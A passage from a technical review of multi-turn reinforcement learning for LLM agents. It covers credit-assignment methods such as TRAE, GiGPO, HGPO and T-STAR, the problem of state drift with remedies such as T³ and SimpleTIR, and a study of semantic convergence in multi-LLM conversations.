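In the RAGEN experiments, Wang and colleagues trained models on Sokoban with different limits on the number of moves per turn, which might seem to test the effect of length. They tested the models on ordinary Sokoban, Sokoban with new symbols, larger Sokoban puzzles and FrozenLake.

| Moves allowed per turn | Sokoban | New symbols | Larger puzzles | FrozenLake |
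|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1% | 13.7% | 1.2% | 11.7% |
| 2 | 16.4% | 21.1% | 3.5% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 19.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% | 20.9% |
| 4 | 27.0% | 27.0% | 5.1% | 20.7% |
| 5 | 28.1% | 25.8% | 6.3% | 21.1% |
| 6 | 33.6% | 31.6% | 6.6% | 18.4% |
| 7 | 22.3% | 28.5% | 3.9% | 19.5% |

Success on Sokoban rises to 33.6% with six moves per turn and falls to 22.3% with seven. The team suggests that longer sequences introduce noisy transitions and dilute the reward. Diluted reward would be consistent with the calculation above, but Sokoban is deterministic, so its transitions can't literally be noisy.

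The table is weak evidence about the effect of the number of turns, because the limit stayed at five throughout. With one move per turn, the model could make only five moves, which puts longer puzzles out of reach however well training assigns credit. With more moves per turn, the model also plans more moves before it sees the grid again. The drop from six to seven moves per turn is about three times the standard error for 256 test puzzles, so the choice of puzzles probably didn't cause it. But the table doesn't include the spread across repeated training runs, and on the other three tests there is either no drop or one small enough to be chance. A proper test of length would keep the task the same and vary the number of turns needed to finish it.

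### How equal credit could lead to copying

In self-correction, a model might fix an error in its first revision and then repeat the corrected answer in the second and third. The final answer is correct, so GRPO rewards all three revisions equally, although only the first improved the answer. Du and colleagues argue that this teaches the model to copy.

Equal credit alone doesn't favor copying on average, but copying can still take over by chance, much as one output does in model collapse. Suppose that after a correct first revision, the model copies its answer 95% of the time and rewrites it 5% of the time, and that the answer stays correct either way. Each rewrite then makes copying less likely by 19 times as much as each copy makes it more likely, so the two effects cancel on average. But if eight attempts reach this point, there is a 66% chance that none of them rewrites the answer, and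 the update then reinforces only copying. If a run of such updates makes rewriting very rare, the model may never produce the rewrites that would reverse the trend.

Copying a correct answer also makes sense, since a rewrite might spoil it. In the main experiments, half of the starting answers in the training data were already correct, and even a perfect method of credit assignment would teach the model to copy those. The harm comes when the model also copies wrong answers. If a rewrite has only a 5% chance of fixing a wrong answer, about two thirds of groups of eight rewrites contain no success, and those groups give the model no evidence that rewriting is better than copying.

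### The copying study

Researchers had seen this problem before it was named. Models trained by reinforcement learning to correct themselves tended to write a good first answer and then barely change it. Du and colleagues credit Kumar and others with a 2024 remedy, a warm-up stage that trained second answers for accuracy while keeping first answers close to the base model's.

In their preliminary study, Du and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base in three ways and had each model revise its answers three times. A larger Qwen model wrote 10,000 examples that begin with a wrong answer and improve it step by step. One model learned to imitate the whole sequence of revisions, another learned to imitate only the last revision, and the third was trained with GRPO.

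None of the three models kept improving over the three rounds, and for all three the edit distance between successive answers shrank exponentially. Credit assignment is a less likely cause, since two of the models learned by imitation, with no reward to assign, and their revisions shrank too. The model that imitated whole sequences was the most repetitive, with nearly all of its responses repeating themselves until they reached the length limit. GRPO could penalize this kind of repetition, and so reduced it.

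Du and colleagues say a second cause is that the base model is poor at revising. It rarely fixed a wrong answer, even with four attempts. They think the two causes are linked, because when successful revisions are rare, a reward for the whole trajectory gives little information about which revision helped.

### How TRAE works

Their remedy, TRAE (tree-structured advantage estimation), replaces independent trajectories with a branching tree:

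1. Start from a question and a first answer, which may be right or wrong.
2. Have the model write two different revisions of that answer, then two revisions of each of those, and then two more of each. The tree has 2, 4 and 8 revisions at its three levels, and its eight paths serve as eight trajectories.
3. Give each revision an immediate reward of 1 if it is correct, 0 if it is wrong and −1 if its format is invalid.
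4. Add the average reward of its descendants, multiplied by 0.5 for the next level and by 0.25 for the level after that.
5. Compare each revision with the others at the same level, by subtracting the level's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation.

The score of a revision at the first level is therefore

$$r + 0.5\,\bar r_{\text{children}} + 0.25\,\bar r_{\text{grandchildren}}$$

A correct revision whose descendants are all correct scores 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. A wrong revision scores 0 + 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375 if half of its children and three quarters of its grandchildren are correct. The tree needs 14 revisions, whereas eight independent trajectories with three revisions each would need 24.

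Only two revisions are compared at the first level, so their advantages are always +1 and −1 unless they tie. A revision that scores 1.75 gets the same advantage whether the other scored 0 or 1.5. This is the most extreme form of GRPO's weakness with near-ties.

The example below shows how the advantages differ from GRPO's. One first revision is correct, and all its descendants copy it. The other is wrong. One of its children corrects the mistake, and the two revisions after that child copy the correction. The other child and the two revisions after it are still wrong. The last column uses TRAE's scores but compares each revision only with its sibling, the other revision of the same answer.

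| Path through the tree | GRPO, judged by the final answer | TRAE | Comparison with the sibling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, copied, copied | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 | +1, +0.58, +0.58 | +1, 0, 0 |
| Wrong, corrected, copied | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 | −1, +0.58, +0.58 | −1, +1, 0 |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | −1.73, −1.73, −1.73 | −1, −1.73, −1.73 | −1, −1, 0 |

TRAE's clearest improvement is in the second row, where GRPO rewards a wrong first revision because a later one fixed it. But TRAE still gives a copy of a correct answer +0.58, as GRPO does, so if TRAE reduces copying, the reason can't simply be that it stops rewarding copies. The copy gets credit for its good starting point because its level also contains revisions of wrong answers. Comparing it only with its siblings removes that credit. *TreeRPO*, an earlier method for mathematical reasoning, groups siblings this way, according to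 *CARL* (2025).

### What TRAE achieved

Du and colleagues compared the methods on six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | First answer | After 1 revision | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 46.2% | 49.0% | 48.5% | 48.8% |
| GRPO | 42.8% | 45.8% | 45.1% | 42.8% |
| DAPO | 40.6% | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.3% |
| TRAE | 46.7% | 54.8% | 56.2% | 56.2% |

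TRAE gains 9.5 points over three revisions, while GRPO has no net gain. However, 8.1 of those points come from the first revision, and the third adds nothing to the average. TRAE makes the model's first revision much better and prevents the later decline, but there is little evidence that the model keeps finding new corrections.

The averages also depend heavily on a few questions, because three of the benchmarks have only 30 or 40 questions each but count as much as the larger ones. GRPO's average falls 3 points between the first and third revision, and about three fifths of that loss comes from four questions. Its decline from 84.3% to 79.8% on GSM8K, a set of over a thousand school problems, is firmer evidence. TRAE rises from 92.5% to 93.0% on the same set.

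On MATH-500, TRAE corrected more wrong answers than GRPO did in every round. It changed fewer than 1% of right answers to wrong ones, and none in the third round.

Changing the discount, the factor of 0.5 in the score, shows how much credit for later effects matters. At a discount of 0, each revision is credited with only its immediate reward, while at 1, later levels count as much as the present one. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 after three revisions.

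| Passes through the training data | Discount 0 | Discount 0.5 | Discount 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.2% | 76.0% | 75.4% |
| 2 | 76.8% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| 3 | 79.0% | 82.4% | 78.2% |

Du and colleagues conclude that crediting a revision for its later effects supports steady improvement. Both versions that do this improve with each pass, but the one with a discount of 1 ends slightly below the one with a discount of 0, which gives no such credit. A discount of 0.5 beats 0 by 3.4 points, more than the 1-point spread between four runs with different random seeds. TRAE scores 12.6 points above GRPO's 69.8% on this test, and 9.2 of those points remain with a discount of 0. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from grading each revision separately rather than from tracing its effects on later ones.

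TRAE's revisions changed the text much more than GRPO's did, which is direct evidence against copying from turn to turn. Higher entropy alone doesn't explain the result, because raising GRPO's upper clipping limit stopped its entropy from collapsing and made its edits slightly larger, but brought no clear gain in accuracy. Larger edits don't necessarily mean more diverse solutions, since a revision can reword the same solution. The paper reports a 58.0% success rate within four attempts for TRAE but no matching figure for GRPO, so it doesn't settle whether TRAE preserves a wider range of solutions.

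Most of the evidence comes from one base model and from mathematics. The appendix adds MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, where TRAE rises from 46.2% to 53.8% over three revisions. GRPO also improves, from 38.4% to 43.0%, with only a slight dip at the end, so the decline with GRPO isn't universal. With Llama 3.1 8B, TRAE improves from 50.0% to 51.6% on MATH-500, but the study compares it with the untrained model, not with GRPO. The study didn't test environments that respond to the model's actions, such as Sokoban or WebShop.

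### Separate rewards for separate turns

Another approach is to reward some turns directly. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment*, Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights to answer trivia questions in two turns. The model searches Wikipedia in the first turn, then reads the result and answers in the second. The first turn earns a reward of 0.2 for a valid search and 0.5 if the result contains the right answer. The final answer earns up to 1.9 for correctness and format.

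Their method computes one advantage from the search rewards, A<sup>T</sup>, and another from the answer rewards, A<sup>O</sup>. The first turn receives A<sup>T</sup> + λA<sup>O</sup>, where λ is the weight on A<sup>O</sup>, and the second receives only A<sup>O</sup>. A baseline adds up the same rewards, computes a single advantage from the sum, and gives it to both turns.

| Training | Valid searches | Search result contains the answer | Exact answer |
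|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% | 4.7% |
| Answer rewards only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All rewards added together | 100% | 74% | 33.5% |
| Separate advantages for each turn | 100% | 79% | 50.1% |

The last two rows are the cleanest comparison of credit assignment in this literature, since both methods use the same rewards and differ only in how they divide them. Separate advantages for each turn raised the share of exact answers by almost 17 points. Searching improved much less, so most of the gain came in the second turn. That makes sense, because a single advantage can penalize a good answer that follows an unlucky search.

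The model trained on answer rewards alone gradually stopped searching. It seems to have lost a useful action, but the result is hard to interpret because the model also ended up worse than before training, even at formatting. The abstract makes interpretation harder by reporting 20% to 30% exact answers and no tool use for the baselines, which matches neither baseline in the table. Zeng and colleagues tracked how often the model searched but didn't measure the variety of its searches or reasoning. The model trained with separate advantages recovered from a sharp drop in searching around steps 230 to 250, so it had not permanently lost the behaviour at that point.

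This approach needs a way to check individual turns. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, notes that a line of algebra can often be checked on its own, whereas the value of a search or a click depends on what it returns. Zeng and colleagues could check the searches only because they already knew the answers.

### Comparing choices made in the same state

If several attempts at a task reach the same state, an algorithm can compare the actions they took next without any new rewards. GiGPO, introduced by Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, does this by finding identical states, such as the same web page, across eight attempts. For each state, it collects the actions taken and the discounted reward that each attempt went on to earn. An action's advantage is its reward relative to those of the other actions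 taken in that state, and GiGPO adds this to the usual advantage of the whole episode.

In one attempt at a WebShop task, the agent opens the second item on a results page, goes back, opens the first item and buys it. In another attempt, it clicks through to the next page and never finds the product. If a purchase earns 1 and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9, opening the first item scores 0.9, opening the second scores 0.73 and going to the next page scores 0. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of about +0.36, +0.19 and −0.54. GRPO would give both item clicks in the successful attempt the same credit. GiGPO gives the click on the first item more credit only because the discount favors the action closer to the purchase, and the click on the wrong item still gets a positive advantage.

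The table gives success rates averaged over three runs, using the version of GiGPO that divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does.

| Model size and task | PPO | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, ALFWorld | 54.4% | 72.8% | 86.7% |
| 1.5 billion, WebShop | 51.5% | 56.8% | 65.0% |
| 7 billion, ALFWorld | 80.4% | 77.6% | 90.8% |
| 7 billion, WebShop | 68.7% | 66.1% | 72.8% |

GiGPO improves on GRPO by 7 to 14 points and adds about half a second to a six-minute training step. PPO also credits each step separately, but it did much worse than GRPO with the small model, so crediting steps separately doesn't guarantee a better result.

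GiGPO depends on repeated states, which arise partly because agents go in circles or try actions that have no effect. Feng and colleagues grouped occurrences of the same state across the eight attempts and tracked the group sizes. Early in training on ALFWorld, over a fifth of the groups had ten or more members, a sign of loops. Such groups were rarer by step 75, and by step 140 most groups had 6 to 8 members, which means all eight attempts were following nearly the same route. The team interprets this as a sign of a coherent and robust policy, since the success rate was above 80%.

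The same pattern would appear in an Echo Trap. Group sizes for solved and unsolved tasks would help tell the two apart, but Feng and colleagues don't report them separately. GiGPO also loses its extra signal as routes converge. If all eight attempts take the same action in a state, the comparison can't show whether another action would have been better.

A second difficulty is that two attempts can reach the same state with different histories. One agent in a kitchen may already have checked the fridge while another hasn't, so the same next move can be sensible for one and wasteful for the other. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) showed that comparing such steps with each other biases the advantages. Its method, HGPO, compares each step within several groups. The broadest group contains all steps in the same state, and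 the narrowest contains only those that also share the last few states. Groups with closer matches get more weight, so with a memory of two earlier states, the three groups have weights of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

Exact matches between histories are scarce. With a memory of four states, only 19% of steps in ALFWorld and 9% in WebShop shared their full history with another step, and training on exact matches alone failed. HGPO's success rate was on average 3.4 points higher than GiGPO's for the small model with a memory of two, but only 0.1 points higher for the large model with a memory of four. He and colleagues explain that larger models take fewer redundant steps, so there is less bias to remove.

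A simpler change, extending the small model's memory from two states to four, raised GiGPO's success on WebShop from 66.5% to 73.2%, while switching to HGPO with the shorter memory raised it to 71.5%. The apparent credit assignment problem may therefore be partly due to limited memory. The two studies also found different effects from the whole-episode advantage. Removing it from GiGPO clearly hurt performance, but adding it to HGPO lowered five of six success rates. He and colleagues suspect that it is too biased to help.

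### Building trees from attempts

The most direct way to value a turn is to return to it and sample several continuations, but in a 50-turn episode, eight continuations from every turn would take about as much computation as 200 full attempts. Branching at only a few points takes far less. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a branch from a random point takes about half as much computation as a full attempt. Four full attempts with six branches each would therefore give 28 results for about the same computation as 16 full attempts.

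T-STAR, the method in *Reason in Chains, Learn in Trees* (Li, Tang and Lan, 2026), merges equivalent steps from existing attempts instead of sampling more attempts. It treats two steps as equivalent if the model would choose its next action with similar probabilities and the earlier actions changed the environment in the same way. The credit for a merged step is the average advantage of the attempts that pass through it. If k attempts share the step and their continuations are independent, this average has 1/k the variance of a single attempt's advantage. The reduction is greatest early in an episode, before the attempts diverge, and disappears once they no longer share steps.

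With a 3-billion-parameter model, adding T-STAR raised success on ALFWorld from 78.8% to 81.7% for GRPO and from 87.6% to 90.1% for GiGPO. On Sokoban puzzles of medium difficulty, it raised GRPO's success from 13.6% to 20.6%. Success rose by 5 to 8 points on tasks of more than 15 steps and by 2 to 4 points on tasks of fewer than 10. The larger gains on longer tasks fit the arithmetic of long episodes better than RAGEN's table does, although the tasks differ in more than length.

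T-STAR also rewrites faulty reasoning where attempts diverge, so it is hard to tell how much of these gains comes from the tree. On ALFWorld, removing the rewriting lowered performance by 11.6 points, and removing the tree-based credit lowered it by 7.3. The complete method added only 2.5 to 3.3 points there, so either these losses are reported on a different scale, or using one part without the other is worse than not using the method at all.

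The method also compares each step with the average of all attempts rather than with its siblings, so a routine step after a good decision still earns credit for that decision. *RTMC* (Wang, Zheng and Xu, 2026) avoids this by averaging the rewards of all attempts that took a given action in a given state, then subtracting the average for the state. *Back to the Definition* (2026) argues that this is essentially GiGPO's estimate. The argument holds when attempts contain identical text, because the updates then add up to the same total. If two attempts choose the same action after different reasoning, *RTMC* gives both the same credit, while GiGPO credits each according to the result of its own attempt, which is partly luck.

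In programming, the error messages from a failed attempt can show what to fix. *MURPHY* (2025) passes reward back to failed programs whose feedback led to a working one. It improved the success rate on the first attempt by up to 6 percentage points over the best earlier methods, with the largest gains on hard problems, but training takes more compute than with GRPO. Passing reward back could discourage copying, since a new program that fails informatively can earn more reward than a repeated one that yields no new feedback.

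### Better scores or more variety

All of these methods raised scores, but a higher score doesn't show that a model explores more, because a policy could also improve by settling on a better routine sooner.

| Method | Compared with | Change in score | Evidence about variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE | GRPO | 42.8% → 56.2% on mathematics after three revisions | Larger edits between answers; entropy |
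| Separate advantages per turn | One advantage from the same rewards | 33.5% → 50.1% exact answers | How often the model searches |
| GiGPO, 7 billion | GRPO | 77.6% → 90.8% on ALFWorld | Attempts converge on one route |
| HGPO, 7 billion, memory of two | GiGPO | 93.3% → 95.4% on ALFWorld | Only the sizes of groups with shared histories |
| T-STAR, 3 billion | GRPO | 78.8% → 81.7% on ALFWorld | Values of alternative steps become more alike |

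Evidence from GiGPO and T-STAR suggests that variety falls late in training. Li, Tang and Lan interpret the shrinking differences between alternatives as a sign that the policy has learned consistent behaviour. That may well be right, but the differences would also shrink if the model stopped trying alternatives that lead to different results.

RAGEN's PPO runs are a further reason for caution, since they collapsed even though their critic could assign credit to each token. Either the critic's estimates were too poor or coarse credit wasn't the main cause. No published test of the newer methods on the RAGEN tasks distinguishes between these explanations. One such test would continue training past the point of collapse and track reward variance with and without finer credit.

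Finer credit doesn't solve the problem of groups with equal rewards either. *TreeHCA* (2026) passes rewards from the ends of a tree back to earlier turns, but when the rewards are equal, it gives every turn an advantage of zero. Finer credit might therefore prevent an Echo Trap, but it is unlikely to help a model recover from one.

Some recent methods collect more information instead of dividing the existing reward. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) replays the environment with the same random events for each alternative. In FrozenLake, this would mean testing two moves against the same slips, so that neither gets credit for better luck. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a judge compare attempts and pick one stretch that may have decided the result, then samples continuations from the beginning and end of that stretch. Both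 methods can try options that the original attempts left out, as long as the policy still produces them.

*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) supplements outcomes with a score for each step. A separate model, which stays fixed during training, reads the record of an attempt and estimates the probability that each step made progress. Scoring a 50-step episode takes a few seconds, and the method adds the result to the advantage from GRPO or GiGPO. This can distinguish between steps even when every attempt fails. But in that case, if the fixed model gives a useless step a high score, training will reinforce that step, with no difference in outcomes to correct the error.

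## State drift: when the model loses track of the situation

Credit assignment methods try to find the turn where an episode went wrong. *State drift* is a proposed explanation for why an agent that has gone wrong often stays wrong. If drift makes the later turns useless, training on them could discourage good exploration earlier in the episode and so contribute to an Echo Trap.

### Three meanings of the term

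Researchers don't agree on what state drift is. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses the term only when the right fact is in the model's context but the model acts on an outdated or incomplete version of it. *LemonHarness Technical Report* (2026) applies it to agents that lose track of which files they have changed and which earlier test results still hold. Even the narrow definition is hard to apply. When a judge from a different model family repeated the first study's labelling, its agreement with the original judge was only 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

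Three problems go by this name or similar ones. In *belief drift*, the model's picture of the situation stops matching the facts. Suppose the model has to find a secret code of three different digits from 1 to 4. It guesses 123, and the feedback shows that all three digits are in the code but each is in the wrong place. Of the 24 possible codes, only 231 and 312 remain. A model that now guesses 132 has lost track, because the feedback ruled out a 1 in first place.

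In *distribution drift*, the model's errors lead it into situations it rarely saw in training. A model that has learned Sokoban only from perfect solutions has never seen the position after a bad push. Reinforcement learning reduces this problem because the model also trains on its own mistakes. But a policy that has narrowed to a few routes visits fewer positions in training, so more of the game's positions become unfamiliar again.

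In *context drift*, the model's context fills with its own earlier text or with odd output from tools, which influences what it writes next. For example, a model that solves problems with Python might receive a long error message and write a garbled reply. Both the error message and the reply are in its context for the next turn.

### How quickly errors add up

Suppose a model updates its belief correctly in 95% of turns and never recovers from an error. The probability that its belief is still right after n turns is 0.95<sup>n</sup>, which is about 60% after 10 turns. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) makes the same argument about long outputs, but adds that feedback from the environment can correct a system's belief about the state. The table shows the effect of these corrections.

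| Turns | No recovery | 20% chance of recovery in each turn | Model reads the full state afresh each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 85% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 81% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 80% | 95% |
| 50 | 8% | 80% | 95% |

The last column fits Sokoban, which shows the whole grid every turn. A model that misreads the grid in turn 2 can still read it correctly in turn 3. A box pushed into a corner stays there, which damages the position but not the model's belief about it. RAGEN's Sokoban runs still collapsed, so an Echo Trap doesn't require belief errors that build up over an episode.

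A model can also describe the situation wrongly even when its input contains the full state. Wang and colleagues found reasoning that didn't match the environment but still received high rewards. This is one reason to reward models for describing the state correctly.

Showing the model the full state doesn't prevent context drift either, because earlier turns usually stay in the context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more errors when their context contains their own past errors. When the researchers kept only the most recent turns, a model with 12 billion weights worked correctly for longer, but this method only suits tasks that don't depend on information from earlier turns. Asking the models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

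According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect disappears when models reason at length before answering. In the same study, a counter stayed accurate when the model wrote it out at every step, while a running sum in the earlier work failed. The counter only had to go up by one, which is easier than keeping a running sum, so the comparison doesn't show how much writing the state down helped.

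*When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tested how much of the drop in score comes from wrong beliefs about the state. Its simulated users revise their requests during a conversation. The model's mean score was 0.367 in these conversations, 0.549 when the researchers also supplied the exact final request, and 0.778 when the whole task was in one clean prompt. Correct information about the state closed about 44% of the gap. The old conversation was still in the context when the final request was supplied, which may account for much of the rest.

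### How drift could reduce exploration

The argument that connects drift with lost diversity has five steps:

1. After some useful turns, the model's belief becomes wrong.
2. Its later actions rest on that belief and bring back little new information. It may repeat a question or an action that has no effect.
3. Training scores the episode as a whole. A failure counts against the useful early turns, while a lucky success counts in favor of the repeated ones.
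4. The model explores less or repeats itself more.
5. Attempts at the same prompt become alike, which gives training less to compare.

Suppose an agent trained with PPO asks a good question, which raises the critic's estimate of its chance of success from 30% to 50%. The agent then loses track of the situation and fails. With RAGEN's settings, the question's advantage is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. If the episode had ended right after the question, with the new estimate in place of the final reward, the advantage would have been 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2.

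This example doesn't yet show that training discourages good questions. If the critic is right, half of the attempts that include the question succeed, and in those the question gets an advantage of +0.7. Its average advantage across all attempts is then +0.2, as it should be, and its negative advantage in failed attempts is part of the noise that comes with many turns. A failure also discourages repetition by making the repeated turns less likely.

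Lucky successes lead more directly to an Echo Trap. If an agent repeats a loop of actions for six turns and then finds the answer by chance, GRPO reinforces the loop along with the answer. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) describes such loops as a recurrent failure that reinforces unproductive behaviour, and attributes them largely to the agent's imperfect model of how the environment works.

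### The belief trap

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, turned the argument into a mathematical theory. Their agents ask questions to discover a hidden fact that stays the same throughout the episode. If b(s*) is the probability that the model assigns to the truth, its distance from a solution is

$$\Psi(b) = -\log b(s^*)$$

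In the code example, a player who considers all 24 codes equally likely starts at 4.6 bits, and correct use of the feedback reduces this to 1 bit. A *belief trap region* is a set of beliefs that the agent cannot leave and in which the distance doesn't fall on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Psi(b_{t+1}) \mid b_t = b] \ge \Psi(b)$$

The proof that such regions exist assumes that a model makes larger errors in updating its belief when that belief is already far from the truth. Zou and colleagues checked this with over 150,000 samples from a task in which the model estimates a person's taste in films. Errors did grow with distance from the truth, with a slope of 0.10 for a model with 7 billion weights and 0.47 for one with 32 billion. The team suggests that smaller models may fall into the trap sooner because their errors grow faster, but in these results the larger model's errors grew faster. The two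 slopes aren't strictly comparable, however, because the fits start at different distances.

A second theorem gives a condition under which useful early actions receive a negative advantage on average. Without discounting, the condition is

$$\kappa\rho > \frac{\Delta}{L}$$

Here Δ is the number of steps from the action to the trap, and L is the number of steps spent in it. The probability the model assigns to the truth falls by at least ρ per step on average, and κ is the smallest rate at which the critic's estimate follows that probability.

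The theorem's assumptions rule this condition out. The condition requires κρL to be greater than Δ, which is at least 1. But κρL is at most the expected fall in the critic's estimate during the trap, and that fall cannot exceed 1 because the estimate lies between 0 and 1. Early advantages might still turn negative in practice, for instance if the critic is inaccurate, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do.

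### Cutting episodes short

The remedy, T³, ends a training episode when the agent stops making progress. In general, this means the set of remaining possibilities has barely shrunk for k turns in a row. Zou and colleagues used a different sign of this for each kind of task. The table gives scores in percent for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights. The score before each arrow is without T³, and the score after it is with T³. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that applies clipping to whole responses instead of single tokens.

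| Task | The episode ends when | PPO | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a number | A guess contradicts earlier feedback | 91.6 → 94.0 | 61.3 → 91.4 | 96.1 → 99.7 |
| Identify hidden circuits | The list of candidates hasn't shrunk for 3 turns | 61.7 → 77.8 | 79.3 → 81.3 | 77.7 → 81.0 |
| Explain a puzzling story | The judge answers "unknown" 5 times in a row | 28.8 → 36.9 | 36.5 → 39.5 | 36.6 → 37.0 |
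| Estimate taste in films | The estimate moves away from the truth for 2 turns | 42.0 → 49.0 | 51.7 → 52.3 | 59.0 → 62.0 |
| Recommend a film | The estimate moves away from the truth for 2 turns | 24.3 → 38.0 | 12.0 → 32.7 | 14.7 → 55.7 |

T³ also made training steadier and used up to 34% fewer tokens. Several of the gains are too small to interpret, since most tests have 300 to 400 questions and the story test has only 100. The largest gains are in recommending films. The untrained model scored 27.7% on this task, and all three methods lowered that score without T³ and raised it with T³.

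The rules for films use the true answer, which might give the model extra help, so Zou and colleagues tried a rule that depends only on how much the model's own estimate is still changing. With PPO, this rule gave scores of 44.3% to 50.7% on estimating taste, depending on the threshold, compared with 49.0% for the original rule.

Some of the benefit comes simply from shorter episodes. On the circuit task with PPO, a 10% chance of ending the episode at every step raised the score from 61.7% to 69.0%, almost half of the gain from T³. A 50% chance reduced it to 13.2%. On the film estimates, random cuts added less than 3 points at best, so the timing of the cuts mattered more there.

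Protecting early turns from penalties can't easily explain the 30-point gain for GRPO in the number game, because GRPO penalizes the early turns of a failed attempt whether or not it ends early. The rule may instead have worked as a penalty for illogical guesses. If an episode that ends early gets no reward, a model that makes such a guess loses the chance to find the number later by trial and error.

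Zou and colleagues also measured the effect on credit directly, using a fixed model trained with PPO and only failed attempts. The first 500 tokens had lower advantages without T³ than with it, and longer episodes lowered them further. This confirms that a long, useless ending can change the credit for early turns. But much of the low credit comes from selecting only failures, so the test doesn't show that good questions lose credit on average. In successful attempts, stopping early at turn 3 lowered the early advantages, which is a reason to avoid overly strict stopping rules.

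None of these tests measured the variety of the agent's questions. T³ could have improved scores by making the model more logical without making it explore more.

### Drift from tool output

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, studied context drift in models that solve mathematics problems with Python. The model writes code, reads the result and continues, for up to five turns at first and up to ten later. Training was stable with one turn, but with several turns, gradients spiked repeatedly and performance collapsed.

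The team's explanation starts with the program's output, which can look very different from the text the model learned from. Training doesn't adjust the probabilities of these output tokens, but they remain in the model's context, and the text it generates becomes more random. It picks unlikely tokens, which become part of the context for the next turn. In one example, the model's text was normal in the first turn, contained unlikely passages in the second and third, and was nonsense in the fourth.

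Unlikely tokens can cause very large updates. The gradient for a token c, measured at the scores from which the model computes its probabilities, is proportional to

$$\sqrt{1 - 2P(c) + \sum_j P(j)^2}$$

where P(c) is the token's probability and the sum covers all possible tokens. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.9 and the rest is thinly spread, this factor is about 0.1. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.001 and another has 0.95, it is about 1.4.

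Clipping also offers less protection in failed attempts, because it doesn't limit the penalty on a token whose probability has risen since the rollout. A token at 0.9 can rise by at most 11%, but one at 0.0001 can become ten times as likely as a side effect of other updates, which makes its penalty ten times as large. A mismatch between the sampling and training software can also distort the ratio of new to old probability that scales the penalty.

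SimpleTIR excludes from the update every episode that contains a *void turn*, in which the model produces neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. The table compares this with other remedies on two mathematics tests, using a 7-billion-parameter model. For the unstable alternatives, it shows the best scores reached within 1,000 updates.

| Training over several turns | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
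|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20.8% | 73.1% |
| Ignore the least likely tokens | 23.3% | 72.8% |
| Ignore tokens with the highest probability ratios | 26.3% | 75.0% |
| Stop at a void turn but train on the episode | 26.1% | 77.3% |
| Remove episodes with a void turn | 50.5% | 88.4% |

The filter clearly works, but the evidence for why it works is weaker. If unlikely tokens were the main cause, ignoring them should have helped more. Xue and colleagues reply that the right threshold is hard to find and that ignoring these tokens doesn't solve the credit assignment problem. They also didn't vary the tool output, for example by rewriting error messages in ordinary language, so the first step in their explanation remains an inference.

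T³ ends an episode early but still trains on what came before. In SimpleTIR, the corresponding method gained only about 5 points on each test, while discarding the whole episode gained far more on AIME, so whether the start of a derailed episode is worth keeping may depend on the task.

Xue and colleagues argue that penalizing the model for late failures pushes it towards answering in a single turn. That would be a loss of diversity caused by drift, but they don't test it separately. They report that their model with 32 billion weights corrected errors in 38.0% of its correct solutions, against 25.8% for another model, ReTool. ReTool started from a different model and learned from examples first, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the filter.

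### Convergence without training

Models can converge even when nobody is training them. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, had three copies of a model talk to each other for 1,000 rounds without a task or a reward. They did this three times with each of five models. They used embeddings to measure how far the meaning of the conversation had moved from the first ten rounds. The cosine distance, which is 0 for texts with the same embedding, averaged only 0.19 over the last 500 rounds. Reddit discussions between people, matched for topic and length, ranged more widely in meaning.

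The weights never changed, so the convergence must have come from the models' existing habits and the text in their context. In shorter runs, movement also slowed when a single model read only its own text. Kong and colleagues tried 13 remedies, and none reliably restored variety. Raising sampling randomness from its minimum to a very high level gave one model a vocabulary 36 times as large, but its distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Reinforcement learning that rewarded diversity made separate runs differ, but only because each repeated its own nonsense.

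A conversation could also stay close to its start because it never moved far, rather than because it narrowed. A separate measure of the range of meanings within equal amounts of text fell by only 0.02 on a scale up to 1. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) instead found that vocabulary became less varied while the meaning stayed diverse and the topic kept moving. The vocabulary results may conflict partly because Kong and colleagues counted all the different words used so far, a total that can never fall.

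These conversations had no environment to supply new information, but they are still a useful control. If an agent repeats itself more in turn 20 than in turn 2, reinforcement learning isn't necessarily the cause. Any comparison with an earlier version of the model therefore has to cover the same number of turns.

### Agents without resets

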